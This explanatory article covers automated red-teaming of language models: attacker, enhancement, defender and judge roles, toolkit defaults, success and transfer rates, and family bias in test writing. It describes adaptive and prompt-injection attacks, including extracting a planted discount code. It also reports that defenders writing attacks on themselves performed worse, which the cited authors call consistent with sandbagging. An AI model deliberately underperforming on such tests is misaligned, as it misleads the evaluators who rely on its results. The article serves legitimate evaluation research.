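# Testing one AI model with attacks built using another: what the results say about other models

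## What do the attacker, enhancement, defender and judge models do?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military exercises and computer security. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it means sending inputs meant to make the model do something it should not, such as leak private data or help with a crime. In its developer guide *Red teaming*, OpenAI recommends the practice alongside ordinary quality tests, which may miss deliberate misuse.

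Testers at first wrote most of these inputs by hand. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known early alternative, in which one language model wrote the test questions, another answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) flagged the offensive answers. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) include that work among the earlier frameworks they compare with their own, and count its evaluation as only partly automated.

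A safety test may pass through four models. An attacker model writes the test, and an enhancement model rewrites it to make it harder to resist or detect. The defender, which many papers call the target, answers it, and a judge model decides whether the defender failed. Practice varies widely and has few settled standards, according to *AI Red-Teaming Design* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The names and the division of labour therefore differ between toolkits.

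### One test from start to finish

Suppose an online shop's chat assistant has a staff discount code in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any customer writes. The assistant may talk about orders and products but must not give out the code.

The test starts with a seed request, which consists of a goal ("get the assistant to reveal the staff discount code") and a criterion for success ("the reply contains the code"). A developer can write both or have a model write them. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart*, a guide to a software kit for building and testing AI agents, describes a generator that reads the assistant's system prompt and its tools (the functions it can call, such as an order look-up), infers which kinds of harm are relevant, and writes goals and criteria for each.

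The attacker model takes the seed request, usually with a description of the shop, and writes a message that a customer might send. The first version tends to ask bluntly for the staff code. The enhancement model rewrites this message into a harder one with the same goal, perhaps by setting it inside a longer story or translating it into a less common language. One model often does both jobs, and a few lines of code can replace the model for simple changes of spelling or encoding.

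Some pipelines then remove duplicates and messages that lost their goal in the rewriting. *Red team Configuration*, the manual for the open-source testing tool Promptfoo, describes a length limit above which the program drops a rewritten message. Other pipelines keep only the messages on which a chosen model failed, which changes what the score measures.

The message now goes to the defender, which also has its system prompt and tools and isn't told that this is a test. The defender produces a reply and any tool calls. The tester has to state exactly what the defender is, because a product may have several guardrails, which are safeguards against harmful use or hijacking. Developers train some guardrails into the model and add others around it. One kind of added guardrail is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming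 Framework*, the page for the DeepTeam toolkit, lists seven ready-made guards, each of which gives a yes-or-no answer about a text before it reaches the model or the user. If the shop has a guard model that blocks any reply containing the code, the assistant can fail the test while the shop's system as a whole passes. *Red teaming*, by Strands Agents, advises testing the complete agent, because some failures, such as an unauthorised refund, can happen only when the tools are present.

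The judge comes last. It takes the conversation and the criterion and returns a verdict. The discount code is easy to judge because a program can search the reply for it, though an assistant might print the code with spaces between the letters, which a plain search would miss. For vaguer harms, testers use one or more language models. Alotaibi and colleagues use three and take the majority vote. The verdict also depends on what information the judge has about the product. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* names missing context as a common cause of wrong verdicts. Scales also differ between tools, so a score of 1 means a complete breach in Strands Agents but a complete pass in Promptfoo.

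*Attack strategies*, by Strands Agents, describes a very similar case. An assistant for orders and products had a discount code planted in its instructions. It revealed the code in reply to a message from the attacker model, and the judge scored the breach 0.95 out of 1.

### Rewriting with and without the defender's replies

An enhancement model can work with or without the defender's answers. *Attack Enhancement Strategies*, an older manual for Confident AI's DeepEval toolkit, sorts enhancement methods partly by this difference. Encodings change the attack's text mechanically, and "one-shot" enhancements send it through a language model once. "Dialogue-based" enhancements also use a language model, but give it the defender's replies so that it can adjust the next attempt.

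In the shop example, the enhancement model rewrites the blunt request with a story around it, without contacting the assistant being tested. A developer can save two hundred of these rewritten messages as a fixed test set and give them unchanged to any assistant, so every assistant tested gets the same messages.

In an adaptive test, the enhancement model sees the assistant's replies. Suppose the assistant refuses and gives a reason. The enhancement model writes a new message that answers that reason, and after six rounds the assistant reveals the code. The wording of the successful message depends on this assistant's earlier refusals. A different assistant would have refused in different words, which would have led to different messages. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes such a loop, in which the program writes follow-up attacks with the earlier attempts as context until one succeeds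 or it reaches the maximum number of attempts. Strands Agents offers five attack methods from published research. Three use an attacker model that adapts to the replies, and two send fixed templates.

Adaptive tests are closer to what a determined human attacker does, and they are better for finding out whether anyone can break a product. They are harder to use for comparing models. Even when the attacker and defender models come from different companies, six rounds of feedback fit the tests closely to the defender. If the tester then gives the successful messages to a third model and it resists most of them, some of that resistance may be real, but some arises because nobody fitted the messages to that model.

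In Alotaibi and colleagues' design, the attacker sends prompts to the defender and gets nothing back, so that no feedback loop can inflate the success rate. They give this as their reason for the design, but ran no experiment to show that it gives better measurements.

An attack generator can also have weaker forms of contact with the defender. A generator that reads the shop's system prompt fits its tests to the shop, but those tests suit any model the shop might install equally well. Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack*, part of the manual for its PyRIT toolkit, describes a function that builds a conversation against a stand-in for the defender. The stand-in is the same model as the attacker, so the messages are shaped by feedback from that model rather than from the defender.

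The attacks in a saved test suite can still change between runs. Strands Agents saves the goals and the names of the attack methods to a file. When a developer replays that file with an adaptive method, the attacker model writes new messages for the new defender, so the two runs have the same goals but may have little text in common. DeepEval's *Red Teaming Quickstart* describes an option that reuses the generated attacks.

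### Success rates and the transfer matrix

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the defender fails. The sample report in the Strands Agents guide has three cases, each attacked with two methods, and four of the six attacks succeed. The success rate is 66.7% by attempts but 100% by cases, because at least one method succeeded in each case. The rate also depends on the score that counts as a breach, which is 0.3 or more by default. One of the four successful attacks scored exactly 0.30, and a threshold of 0.5 would lower the rate by attempts to 50%. The report is only an illustration, but anyone who publishes a real success rate has also chosen what to count and where to set the threshold.

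To test whether a weakness extends beyond one model, testers also need the term "source model", which means the model against which an attack was developed or first succeeded. The source model can be different from the attacker model. For example, if a GPT model writes a message and revises it until an assistant built on Claude fails, GPT is the attacker and Claude is the source.

The transfer rate is then the share of attacks successful on the source model that also succeed on another model:

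transfer rate from A to B = (attacks that succeed on both A and B) ÷ (attacks that succeed on A)

A transfer matrix shows these rates for several models, with a row for each source and a column for each defender. In an invented example, testers develop 100 attacks against model A, which fails on 60. They try those 60 on model B, which fails on 24. They also develop 100 attacks against B, which fails on 30, and A fails on 21 of those 30. They then repeat each successful attack on the model it was developed against, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A fails again on 54 of its 60, and B on 24 of its 30.

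| Source model | Defender A | Defender B |
|---|---|---|
| A (60 successful attacks) | 54/60 = 90% | 24/60 = 40% |
| B (30 successful attacks) | 21/30 = 70% | 24/30 = 80% |

The diagonal cells, 90% and 80%, are re-run rates, the share of successful attacks that succeed again on the model they were built on. These rates are a more realistic baseline than 100%. If one attack in ten fails when repeated on A, some of the failures on B are also due to chance.

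The other two cells are 40% from A to B and 70% from B to A. A may simply be easier to break, whatever the origin of the attack, since it failed on 60 of the attacks aimed at it and B failed on only 30 of those aimed at B. The gap therefore doesn't establish that attacks developed against B are more general.

It also helps to test B on the attacks that failed against A. Suppose B fails on 4 of the 40 attacks that A withstood, or 10%. B then fails four times as often on attacks that beat A as on attacks that A withstood, so A's failures help predict B's, though perhaps only because certain attacks are strong against any model. Over all 100 attacks, B fails on 28%. The 40% in the table comes from the same experiment but counts only the 60 attacks that beat A.

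Alotaibi and colleagues run 500 text samples with three types of prompt through every pairing of attacker and defender. The rows of the resulting grid are the attackers, which wrote the tests without receiving any replies. The tests therefore have no source model in the sense above, and the grid is not a transfer matrix. A grid of this kind can show how much the choice of attacker matters, but not whether a weakness found in one defender appears in another.

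### Which model fills which role in current toolkits

The manuals current in 2026 differ in how far they separate the roles. By default, Strands Agents uses one Claude model for every role except the defender. That model writes the attacks, judges progress during them, checks whether the attacker has declined to take part, and gives the final verdict. The developer can set the attacker and the judge separately. The guide's example doesn't specify a model for the defender, so a developer who supplies a Claude-based assistant may end up with one model in all four roles.

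Promptfoo has a separate setting for the defender, and changing it does not affect how attacks are generated. Another setting controls both the model that writes attacks and the model that judges replies, so a developer who switches it to a local Llama model may have Llama grading the results of its own attacks. The developer can override the judge separately. The default is unclear. According to one passage of Promptfoo's manual, attacks come from an OpenAI model through the developer's own account, but according to another, they come from Promptfoo's remote service. If a test report gives only "default settings", readers can't tell which model wrote the tests.

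Microsoft's *Attack Configuration* defines these roles most clearly. PyRIT calls the defender the "objective target" and the attacker model the "adversarial target", and the developer chooses the converters (the enhancement step) and scorers separately. The two targets are usually different deployments, but both can use the same model. In one code example in Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, the defender's model is also the judge's, so it grades its own reply. This is probably to keep the tutorial short, but developers often reuse tutorial code in real tests.

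DeepEval has separate settings for writer, judge and defender, and its sample configuration puts versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in two of them.

| Toolkit | Writes the attacks | Judges | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents, default | a Claude model | the same Claude model | set by the developer |
| Promptfoo, default | an OpenAI model or Promptfoo's remote service | GPT-5 | set by the developer |
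| Microsoft's PyRIT | set by the developer | set by the developer | set by the developer |
| DeepEval, sample file | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |

In *Introduction*, an older DeepEval manual, Confident AI made GPT-3.5 Turbo the default model for writing attacks and said it could work better than GPT-4o, because more advanced models filter requests for attacks more strictly. In the sample file, this means GPT-3.5 Turbo writes attacks to test a model nearly identical to itself.

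Anyone who reads a score from such a test needs to find out whether the choice of test-writing model distorts the score, and whether the score holds for any model other than the one tested.

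## Why not let the defender write its own tests?

Testing a model with attacks it wrote itself saves the developer from choosing and running a second model, but the model may be a poor attacker. If it is safety-trained, it may refuse to write attacks or write weak ones, even though one might expect it to be good at finding its own weak points. Even a willing model may lack the ability to challenge a strong defender. In all these cases the attack success rate is low, and anyone who looks only at the rate will mistake the attacker's failure for the defender's resistance.

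### Refusals and weak attacks

Developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests, and a request for an attack usually looks like one, even when it comes from a tester. In preliminary runs for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) had the same trouble with most of the models they tried in *ATTCK-R*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, 100 harmful goals to pursue against each of three defenders. It produced usable attacks for 16, 21 and 17 of the goals, respectively, and most of those attacks were weak. Some of its failures were plain refusals. In others, the output had the right format but contained no real attack, so a program that checks only the format would accept it.

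Only Qwen-3 models wrote attacks for the full range of goals, and a defender's score depends heavily on which model attacks it. The small defender Llama-3.2-1B failed on 84% of the goals when Qwen-3 models attacked it. Llama-3.3-70B wrote usable attacks for only 16% of the goals, so with it as the attacker, the small defender's failure rate could not have exceeded 16%. Llama-3.3-70B was also tested as a defender, and it failed on 66% of the goals against Qwen-3 attackers. Rahman and colleagues did not set it to attack itself. If it had written usable attacks at the same 16% rate, it would have missed most of those failures.

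The result also depends on how the testing software handles a refusal by the attacker model. Suppose the attacker replies that it can't help, and the program passes this reply to the shop assistant from the earlier example. The assistant gives a polite, harmless answer, and the judge records a successful defence. Strands Agents checks each attacker message for refusals before sending it, and normally marks a refused attack as an error rather than a defence. The guide advises developers who see many such errors to replace the attacker instead of concluding that the defender is robust.

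Leaving refusals out of the count doesn't fully solve the problem. If an attacker refuses 80 of 100 goals and the defender fails on 10 of the other 20, the attack success rate is 10% counting the refusals and 50% without them. Neither is a good estimate for all 100 goals, since the attacker probably refused the most harmful ones.

Owiredu-Ashley trained a Llama model specifically to play the attacker, and even that model sometimes refused. In the main experiment, it refused in three of 41 rounds, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is a small share, but the experiment had only five conversations per defender. Gemini failed in one of its five and Claude Opus 4.6 in two, so one more successful attack on Gemini would have removed the difference between them.

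In preliminary conversations of up to 30 turns, the same attacker, though willing to attack, began to drop its goal after about 15 turns and copy the defender's friendly tone. By the end it was sending messages such as "Thank you for your thoughtful insights". In a log, the defender would appear to have resisted for 30 turns, although the attack had stopped halfway through.

### Who explains the failure, and who writes the next attack?

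These problems arise when a model has to write an attack. A defender may more readily explain why an attack failed. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested the two tasks separately.

Their defenders were AI agents (models that use tools and take actions) in simulated telecom, office-workflow, customer-records and coding systems. In direct attacks, a user told the agent to do something harmful. In indirect attacks, the harmful instruction was in outside material that the agent came across during ordinary work. After each attempt, a program checked the simulation to see whether the attack had succeeded. If it had failed, a critic explained what had stopped it, and a proposer used the explanation to write the next attack.

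The defender could act as critic or proposer in the same session in which the attack had failed. An external critic or proposer worked in a separate session, meaning a new conversation that did not continue from the defender's. Kang and colleagues compared three arrangements:

| Critic | Proposer | Success, direct attacks | Success, indirect attacks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
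| Defender | External | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Defender | Defender | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

Using the defender as critic raised overall success by 5.9 percentage points. Using it as proposer as well lowered success by 17 points.

Refusals explain part of that drop. They occurred in 13.9% of tasks when the defender only criticised and in 47.8% when it also had to write the next attack. Measured per step, they rose from 10.1% to 33.0%. The increase varied widely between agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. With GPT-5.1 in the OpenClaw framework, refusals went from almost none to 84% of tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's framework, they stayed between 71% and 80% in all three arrangements, and success fell by only a few points when the defender took over proposing attacks.

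The most informative case is GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK. It refused in only 3.6% of tasks when it proposed attacks on itself, yet the attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 60.6% for direct attacks and from 66.1% to 44.1% for indirect ones. Refusals would account for about 4 of the 25 points lost on direct attacks. Most of the loss must therefore come from the model writing less effective attacks, which a tester would not notice by counting refusals.

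Kang and colleagues call the pattern consistent with sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, but they make no claim about the model's motive. Some of the gap may instead come from a difference in working conditions. An external proposer has a context set up for attacking and can keep a record of earlier attempts and their outcomes, while the defender's session is full of the ordinary task it was doing.

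The effect is also smaller in a newer model. With GPT-5.5, tested on a subset of the tasks, an external proposer with the defender as critic again did best in all four comparisons (two frameworks, each with direct and indirect attacks), but it led the defender doing both jobs by only 2.4 to 10.6 points. Only the winner stayed the same in the table, although Kang and colleagues write that all three arrangements kept their earlier order. In three of the four comparisons, the defender doing both jobs beat the fully external arrangement, for example by 59.3% to 56.0% for direct attacks in the Agents SDK. This also happened once in the main experiment, where the defender doing both jobs reached 41.3% for indirect attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 26.8% for the external pair.

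The paper leaves out several details needed to judge these numbers, including the number of tasks, the number of attempts per attack and how much the results vary between runs. Its detailed tables for telecom and office workflow contain identical figures, which looks like a copying error. The 17-point drop is large and appears in every framework and domain, so I expect it would appear again in a repeat with the same models.

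The defender's criticism also produces a gain in every framework, but the 5.9-point gain is small enough that the missing error estimates matter more.

### What an outside attacker loses

An outside critic sees only what the testing software passes on, such as the attack, the final reply and perhaps a transcript. Suppose an attack plants an instruction to reveal the discount code, and the shop assistant replies with an ordinary order summary. The assistant may have recognised the attack or followed a higher-priority instruction from the developer, or the order look-up may have returned an error before the assistant reached the planted text. Each case calls for a different next attempt, but the reply looks the same in all three.

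Kang and colleagues measured how much this information helps by removing the defender's reasoning, the working-out that some models produce before they answer, and keeping the rest of the session. The defender then criticised the failed attack from what was left, and an external proposer wrote the next one. For Claude Opus 4.7, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 25% for direct attacks and from 31% to 17% for indirect ones. For GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK, it fell by 6 and 15 points respectively. The critic was the same model with and without the reasoning, so the drop comes from the missing information.

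The information seems to matter most when an attack has to persist through several steps. In direct attacks on the office-workflow system, replacing the external critic with the defender raised the success rate from 44.4% to 66.7%, the largest gain in any domain.

Real attackers usually lack this information too. Someone who plants an instruction in a document can't ask the agent why it ignored it. A success rate that relies on the defender's own criticism is therefore a better measure of how weak the defender is than of how often outsiders would succeed. As with other adaptive tests, the attacks are also less suitable for comparing models.

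### A separate session or a separate model?

Within each comparison, Kang and colleagues used the same underlying model as defender, critic and proposer, so "external" in their results means a different session of that model. The 85.5% success rate against GPT-5.1 came from attacks that GPT-5.1 wrote in another conversation, using the defender's criticism. The experiment supports separating the roles, but it does not show that a tester needs a different model.

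To show that, researchers would have to keep the defender and its criticism fixed, and compare a fresh session of the same model with a proposer from another developer. Kang and colleagues did not do this. Alotaibi and colleagues gave the roles to different models but left a comparison with a single well-prompted model to future work.

A developer with one model can therefore start by using a new session, with its own instructions, as the attacker. The developer needs another model if the first refuses in every session, and may want one if models score differently on tests written by models in their own family. Another model may also be better at attacking.

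### Attackers weaker than the defender

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the attacker's ability matters, using more than 600 pairings drawn from 22 attackers and 29 defenders. The researchers had removed the attacker models' refusals so that differences in success would reflect ability rather than willingness.

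Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. To get success rates close to a worst case for the defender, the researchers used up to four published attack methods for each pair of attacker and defender and kept the result of the best one.

They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology correlated more strongly with success than scores in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion.

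For each defender, they then fitted a line relating success to the gap in capability:

gap = logit(attacker's exam score) − logit(defender's exam score)

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

The logit of a proportion p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% is a larger change than a rise from 50% to 55%. The slope k sets how quickly success rises as the attacker gets stronger, and b sets the success rate when attacker and defender have equal scores.

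Llama-3.1-8B, a small defender with an exam score of 41%, has a k of 1.45 and a b of −0.43. Putting different attackers into its equation gives these predictions:

| Attacker, with refusals removed | Exam score | Predicted success against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 40% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 14% |

On these figures, a strong outside attacker would find far more than the defender would by attacking itself, but a weak one would find less.

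The value of b differs a lot between defenders. For Qwen2.5-32B it is 2.98, which means that an equally capable attacker would succeed on about 95% of requests, so a stronger model isn't needed to show that this defender is weak. But when the gap was below −3.5, success never exceeded 20%. A gap of −3.5 corresponds to an attacker with an exam score of 21% and a defender with a score of 90%.

Panfilov and colleagues also give a summary line for all defenders except four early Llama models that fitted poorly. Its k is 1.73 and its b is −0.79, which predicts 31% success when attacker and defender are equally capable. This is hard to reconcile with their separate results for each defender. Of the 23 defenders left after the same exclusions, 22 have a higher b than the summary line. The median is 1.23, which would mean 77% success at equal capability. The paper doesn't explain the difference,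 so the direction of the trend is much better established than the success rate to expect at a given gap.

The four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of their safety training. Exam scores are therefore an incomplete measure of how well a model defends itself. They may also underestimate attackers trained specifically to attack. The line fits worse for some of the most capable defenders, accounting for only about 30% of the variation in success rates for OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 75% for Llama-3.1-8B.

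Another difficulty with the idea of a gap is that each defender's own score is constant, so the line fitted to its results shows only that stronger attackers do better. The evidence that a defender's own capability protects it comes from comparing defenders, which also differ in safety training.

The researchers also counted empty or badly formatted attacker output as a failed attack, whereas Strands Agents would normally record an error. This rule is reasonable for measuring an attacker's ability, but in a test of a defender it would make the defender look stronger whenever the attacker failed to produce a usable message.

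Someone testing a leading model may have trouble finding a strong attacker model that doesn't refuse to write attacks. Strands Agents recommends models with less safety training or open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) because they refuse less often, but warns that weaker and open-weight models more often produce empty or malformed messages. A published success rate should therefore come with some description of how strong the attacker was.

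## Do models score better on tests written by their own family?

A tester who has found a capable attacker model that doesn't refuse the task still has to decide whether it matters that the attacker and defender belong to the same family. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training recipe. The own-family effect is how much a model's score changes because a model from its own family wrote the test, after accounting for the test's difficulty.

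Most of the evidence comes from capability benchmarks, which test skills such as coding and reasoning, not from attack tests. The score on a capability benchmark is the share of correct answers. To compare the two, we can score an attack test by the share of attacks the defender withstands, so that a higher score is better on both.

### Reasons to expect an effect in either direction

Models in the same family are trained on similar text and tend to phrase things alike, so a test written by one may be easier for the others to follow. A model also can't write questions about facts it never learned, and others in its family probably lack many of the same facts, so its test will rarely cover what they don't know.

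Even shared mistakes can raise a model's score. The model that writes a test question usually writes the answer key too, so if it has learned a wrong date, the key will contain that date. A model from the same family that has learned the same wrong date will be marked correct, while an unrelated model that gives the right date will be marked wrong.

But shared blind spots can also lower a score. A model asked for trick questions will tend to write wrong options that it could mistake for the right answer, and its relatives may make the same mistake. This seems more likely to matter in attack tests, which have no answer key to share. An attacker might use wording that its whole family treats as harmless. It might also use only the kinds of attack that its family's safety training already covers, which would make its relatives look safer than they are.

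### Separating the family effect from difficulty

A simple additive model keeps the possible causes apart:

score = ability of the test-taker + ease of the test set + δ, if writer and test-taker share a family

Here δ (delta) is the own-family effect in points. It is positive if models do better on their relatives' tests. In an invented example, models A and B each write a test set, and both models take both sets:

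| Test-taker | A's tests | B's tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 58 |

Both models score higher on A's tests than on B's, A by 20 points and B by 12, so A's tests must be easier. A's 20-point gap therefore can't all be a family advantage.

Comparing the two models on the same tests removes the effect of test difficulty. On A's tests, A leads by 10 points, which is its lead in ability plus the family advantage, δ. On B's tests, B has the family advantage, so A leads by only 2 points, which is its lead in ability minus δ. The two leads differ by 8 points, or twice δ, so δ is 4 and A's lead in ability is 6. Of the 20 points A drops on B's tests, 4 come from losing the family advantage and 16 from B's tests being harder.

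The calculation needs at least two families that each write and take tests. With exactly two, δ is an average of their effects, so A might gain 8 points from its own tests while B gains none. A third family makes it possible to estimate each effect separately.

The calculation also assumes that nothing besides family favours particular pairings of test writer and test taker. If A writes mostly chemistry questions and happens to be good at chemistry, the calculation counts its advantage on those questions as a family effect.

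### Comparisons that leave difficulty or ability in

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a model searches a user's emails, calendar and documents for a hidden problem at work and chooses an action to fix it. In a side experiment, three models each wrote 53 of these tasks, and GPT-5, the only model tested, attempted all of them. Retrieval F1 measures how well it found the relevant documents, penalizing both missed documents and irrelevant ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

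| Writer of the tasks | GPT-5's retrieval F1 | GPT-5's end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.951 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.882 | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.564 | 26.4% |

Pasternak and colleagues conclude that a single model writing the data can leave family-specific patterns in it, which related models use as shortcuts. The fall in F1 fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well if Claude wrote harder tasks, with irrelevant documents that looked more relevant. In the additive model, GPT-5's drop is the difference in ease plus δ, and there are no results from a second test-taker to separate the two. If Claude had taken the same three sets and its score had dropped just as far on its own tasks, difficulty would be the better explanation.

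The success rates also fit the family explanation poorly. The two GPT writers' rates differ by almost 22 percentage points, while those of GPT-5-mini and Claude differ by less than 4, or about two tasks out of 53.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses many more models, but its measure of family bias has the same weakness. The measure is a family's accuracy on its own questions minus its accuracy on other families' questions. On an English computer-science set, with eight models writing questions and twelve answering them, the results range from +2.6 points for GPT to −9.1 for Claude. Zheng and colleagues call the measure descriptive because a family may just write harder questions.

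Their other figures allow a rough correction. They report how often the whole panel of test-takers answered each writer's automatically graded questions correctly, and that gives an estimate of each set's ease:

| Family | Own questions minus others' | Ease of its questions relative to others' | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
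| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Qwen and Claude appeared to do badly on their own questions because they wrote the two hardest sets. After correcting for difficulty, Qwen's disadvantage becomes a small advantage, and seven of the eight families have an advantage or disadvantage of no more than about a point. Claude's remaining disadvantage is based on 243 answers to its own questions, and chance could explain a good part of it. It may also come from the open-ended questions, which the difficulty estimate leaves out.

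The opposite mistake is to compare different test-takers on the same set. Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, asked models to find what is wrong in a passage, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. Four models each wrote a set of 700 problems, and twelve models took all four sets. For each set, the "Bias Index" is the average score of models from the same family as the set's writer minus the average score of all other models. It was −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, 2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for Llama. Yoa and colleagues take these values to confirm that no family has an advantage.

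That conclusion doesn't follow, because the index reflects both δ and differences in ability. A family with a weak member will score low on its own set and on the other families' sets. The sample includes two weak models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored far below the larger models in their families on all four sets.

The published values also don't match the paper's own accuracy tables. Applying the stated formula to all twelve models gives +13.9 for GPT, −4.8 for Gemini, −9.1 for Claude and +4.3 for Llama. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the published near-zero values can't count as evidence. The recalculated values aren't better estimates of family bias, because they still partly reflect the models' ability.

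### Results from crossed designs

The same accuracy tables contain what the additive model needs, because all four writers also took all four sets. These are their scores on the first version of the problems, before the writers made them harder:

| Test-taker | GPT-4o's problems | Gemini's problems | Claude's problems | Llama's problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 83.3% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
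| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.7% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 82.7% | 89.3% | 92.4% |

Much of the variation clearly comes from differences in how hard the problems are. All four models, including Gemini itself, scored 8 to 11 points lower on Gemini's problems than on GPT-4o's.

For GPT-4o and Claude, the calculation used in the invented example gives a δ of about 2.1 points. δ is positive for all six pairs of models, ranging from 0.6 to 2.1 points with an average of 1.6. With 700 problems per set, the standard error of that average (its typical error from chance) is about 0.7 points. This is modest evidence for a small own-family advantage among these four models.

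The pattern disappears in the final version of the problems, where the six values run from −3.1 to +3.7 and average −0.5. But Yoa and colleagues made each problem harder until the writer's own model failed it or the attempts ran out, which lowers that model's score on its own set. The final problems therefore can't show that the earlier advantage was an accident.

In the full procedure, a model screens the problems for flaws and ambiguity. In a side experiment without this screening, GPT-4o scored 68.3% on its own problems, about 3 points above Gemini, Claude and Llama. On a screened set, also written by GPT-4o, the four models scored within a point of each other. Screening may remove part of the family advantage, because a faulty problem can have an answer key that only the writer and its relatives would agree with. But this comparison used only one pair of problem sets, so a change of 3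 points could be chance.

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,800 code-completion tasks, has the best design for testing this. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about a third of the tasks. Nine newer models, six of them from the same families as the three that wrote the tasks, attempted the full set. The main score came from running the completed code against hidden checks, so no judge model could favour models from its own family.

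Kumarappan and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that here predicts whether a given model passes a given task. It had separate terms for the test-taker, the writer's family, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the completion, plus a term for cases where writer and test-taker shared a family. This last term corresponds to δ, but is measured in log-odds instead of points. The specialisation problem is also smaller here, because each writer produced the same number of candidate tasks for every combination of language and task type. No writer's tasks were therefore weighted towards a language, such as Java, in which another model from its family might be especially strong.

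The same-family term was "small and not statistically significant". The paper gives neither its value nor its margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the data rule out an advantage of, say, two points. Kumarappan and colleagues add that the nine models ranked similarly on each writer's tasks, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). But that similarity doesn't rule out a small family effect. The models' pass rates run from 18% to 43.5%, so a two-point effect would leave most of the ranking unchanged, though it could decide first place, where GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.2 points.

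The models that wrote the tests in *DevBench* were also at least a generation older than the models tested, a gap Kumarappan and colleagues chose deliberately to keep writing and testing separate. GPT-4o's habits may have little in common with those of GPT-5.5. The effect could be larger when a developer tests a model with attacks written by a current model from the same family.

These results make it plausible that models score a point or two higher on ordinary questions written by their own family, but they give little support to family as the explanation for drops of 20 or 30 points. We don't know whether models do better or worse against attacks built using their own family. Alotaibi and colleagues' grid of attackers and defenders could be used to estimate this if the same families appear on both sides.

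### The judge as a second source of family bias

A judge can favour its own family even when an unrelated model wrote the test. Suppose a GPT judge scores the shop assistant more leniently when it runs on GPT than when it runs on Claude. The GPT version then looks safer on every test set, whichever model wrote it. In the additive model, this raises the GPT version's apparent ability and leaves δ unchanged, so a tester who has ruled out a writer effect can still get a biased ranking.

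*BenchBench* could have this problem because a Gemini model graded about 22% of the answers, mostly to open-ended questions, and other Gemini models were among the test-takers. If the grader favored Gemini's answers by a constant amount, the effect would largely cancel out when Zheng and colleagues compare Gemini's accuracy on its own questions with its accuracy on other families' questions. It would not cancel out if some models wrote more open-ended questions than others.

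Yoa and colleagues provide a measured example of a judge that may agree with its own family. They asked four models to review two sets of problems by GPT-4o, one of which GPT-4o had also screened for quality:

| Reviewer | Approved, unscreened set | Approved, set screened by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.0% | 100.0% |

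GPT-4o approved its own unscreened problems less often than the other reviewers did, so there is no sign of simple favouritism towards its own writing. Screening raised its approval by 49 points, against 35 for Claude and 22 for Llama. One explanation for the larger rise is that GPT-4o used the same standards for reviewing as for screening, and so agreed with its earlier verdicts.

This comparison is confounded because GPT-4o started lowest and had the most room to rise, while Gemini had almost none. On the logit scale from the previous section, which partly corrects for this, GPT-4o's approval rises by 2.4 and Claude's by 2.0, a much smaller gap. Separating self-agreement from general strictness would require Claude to screen a comparable set as well. If Claude's approval then rose the most, self-agreement would be the more likely cause.

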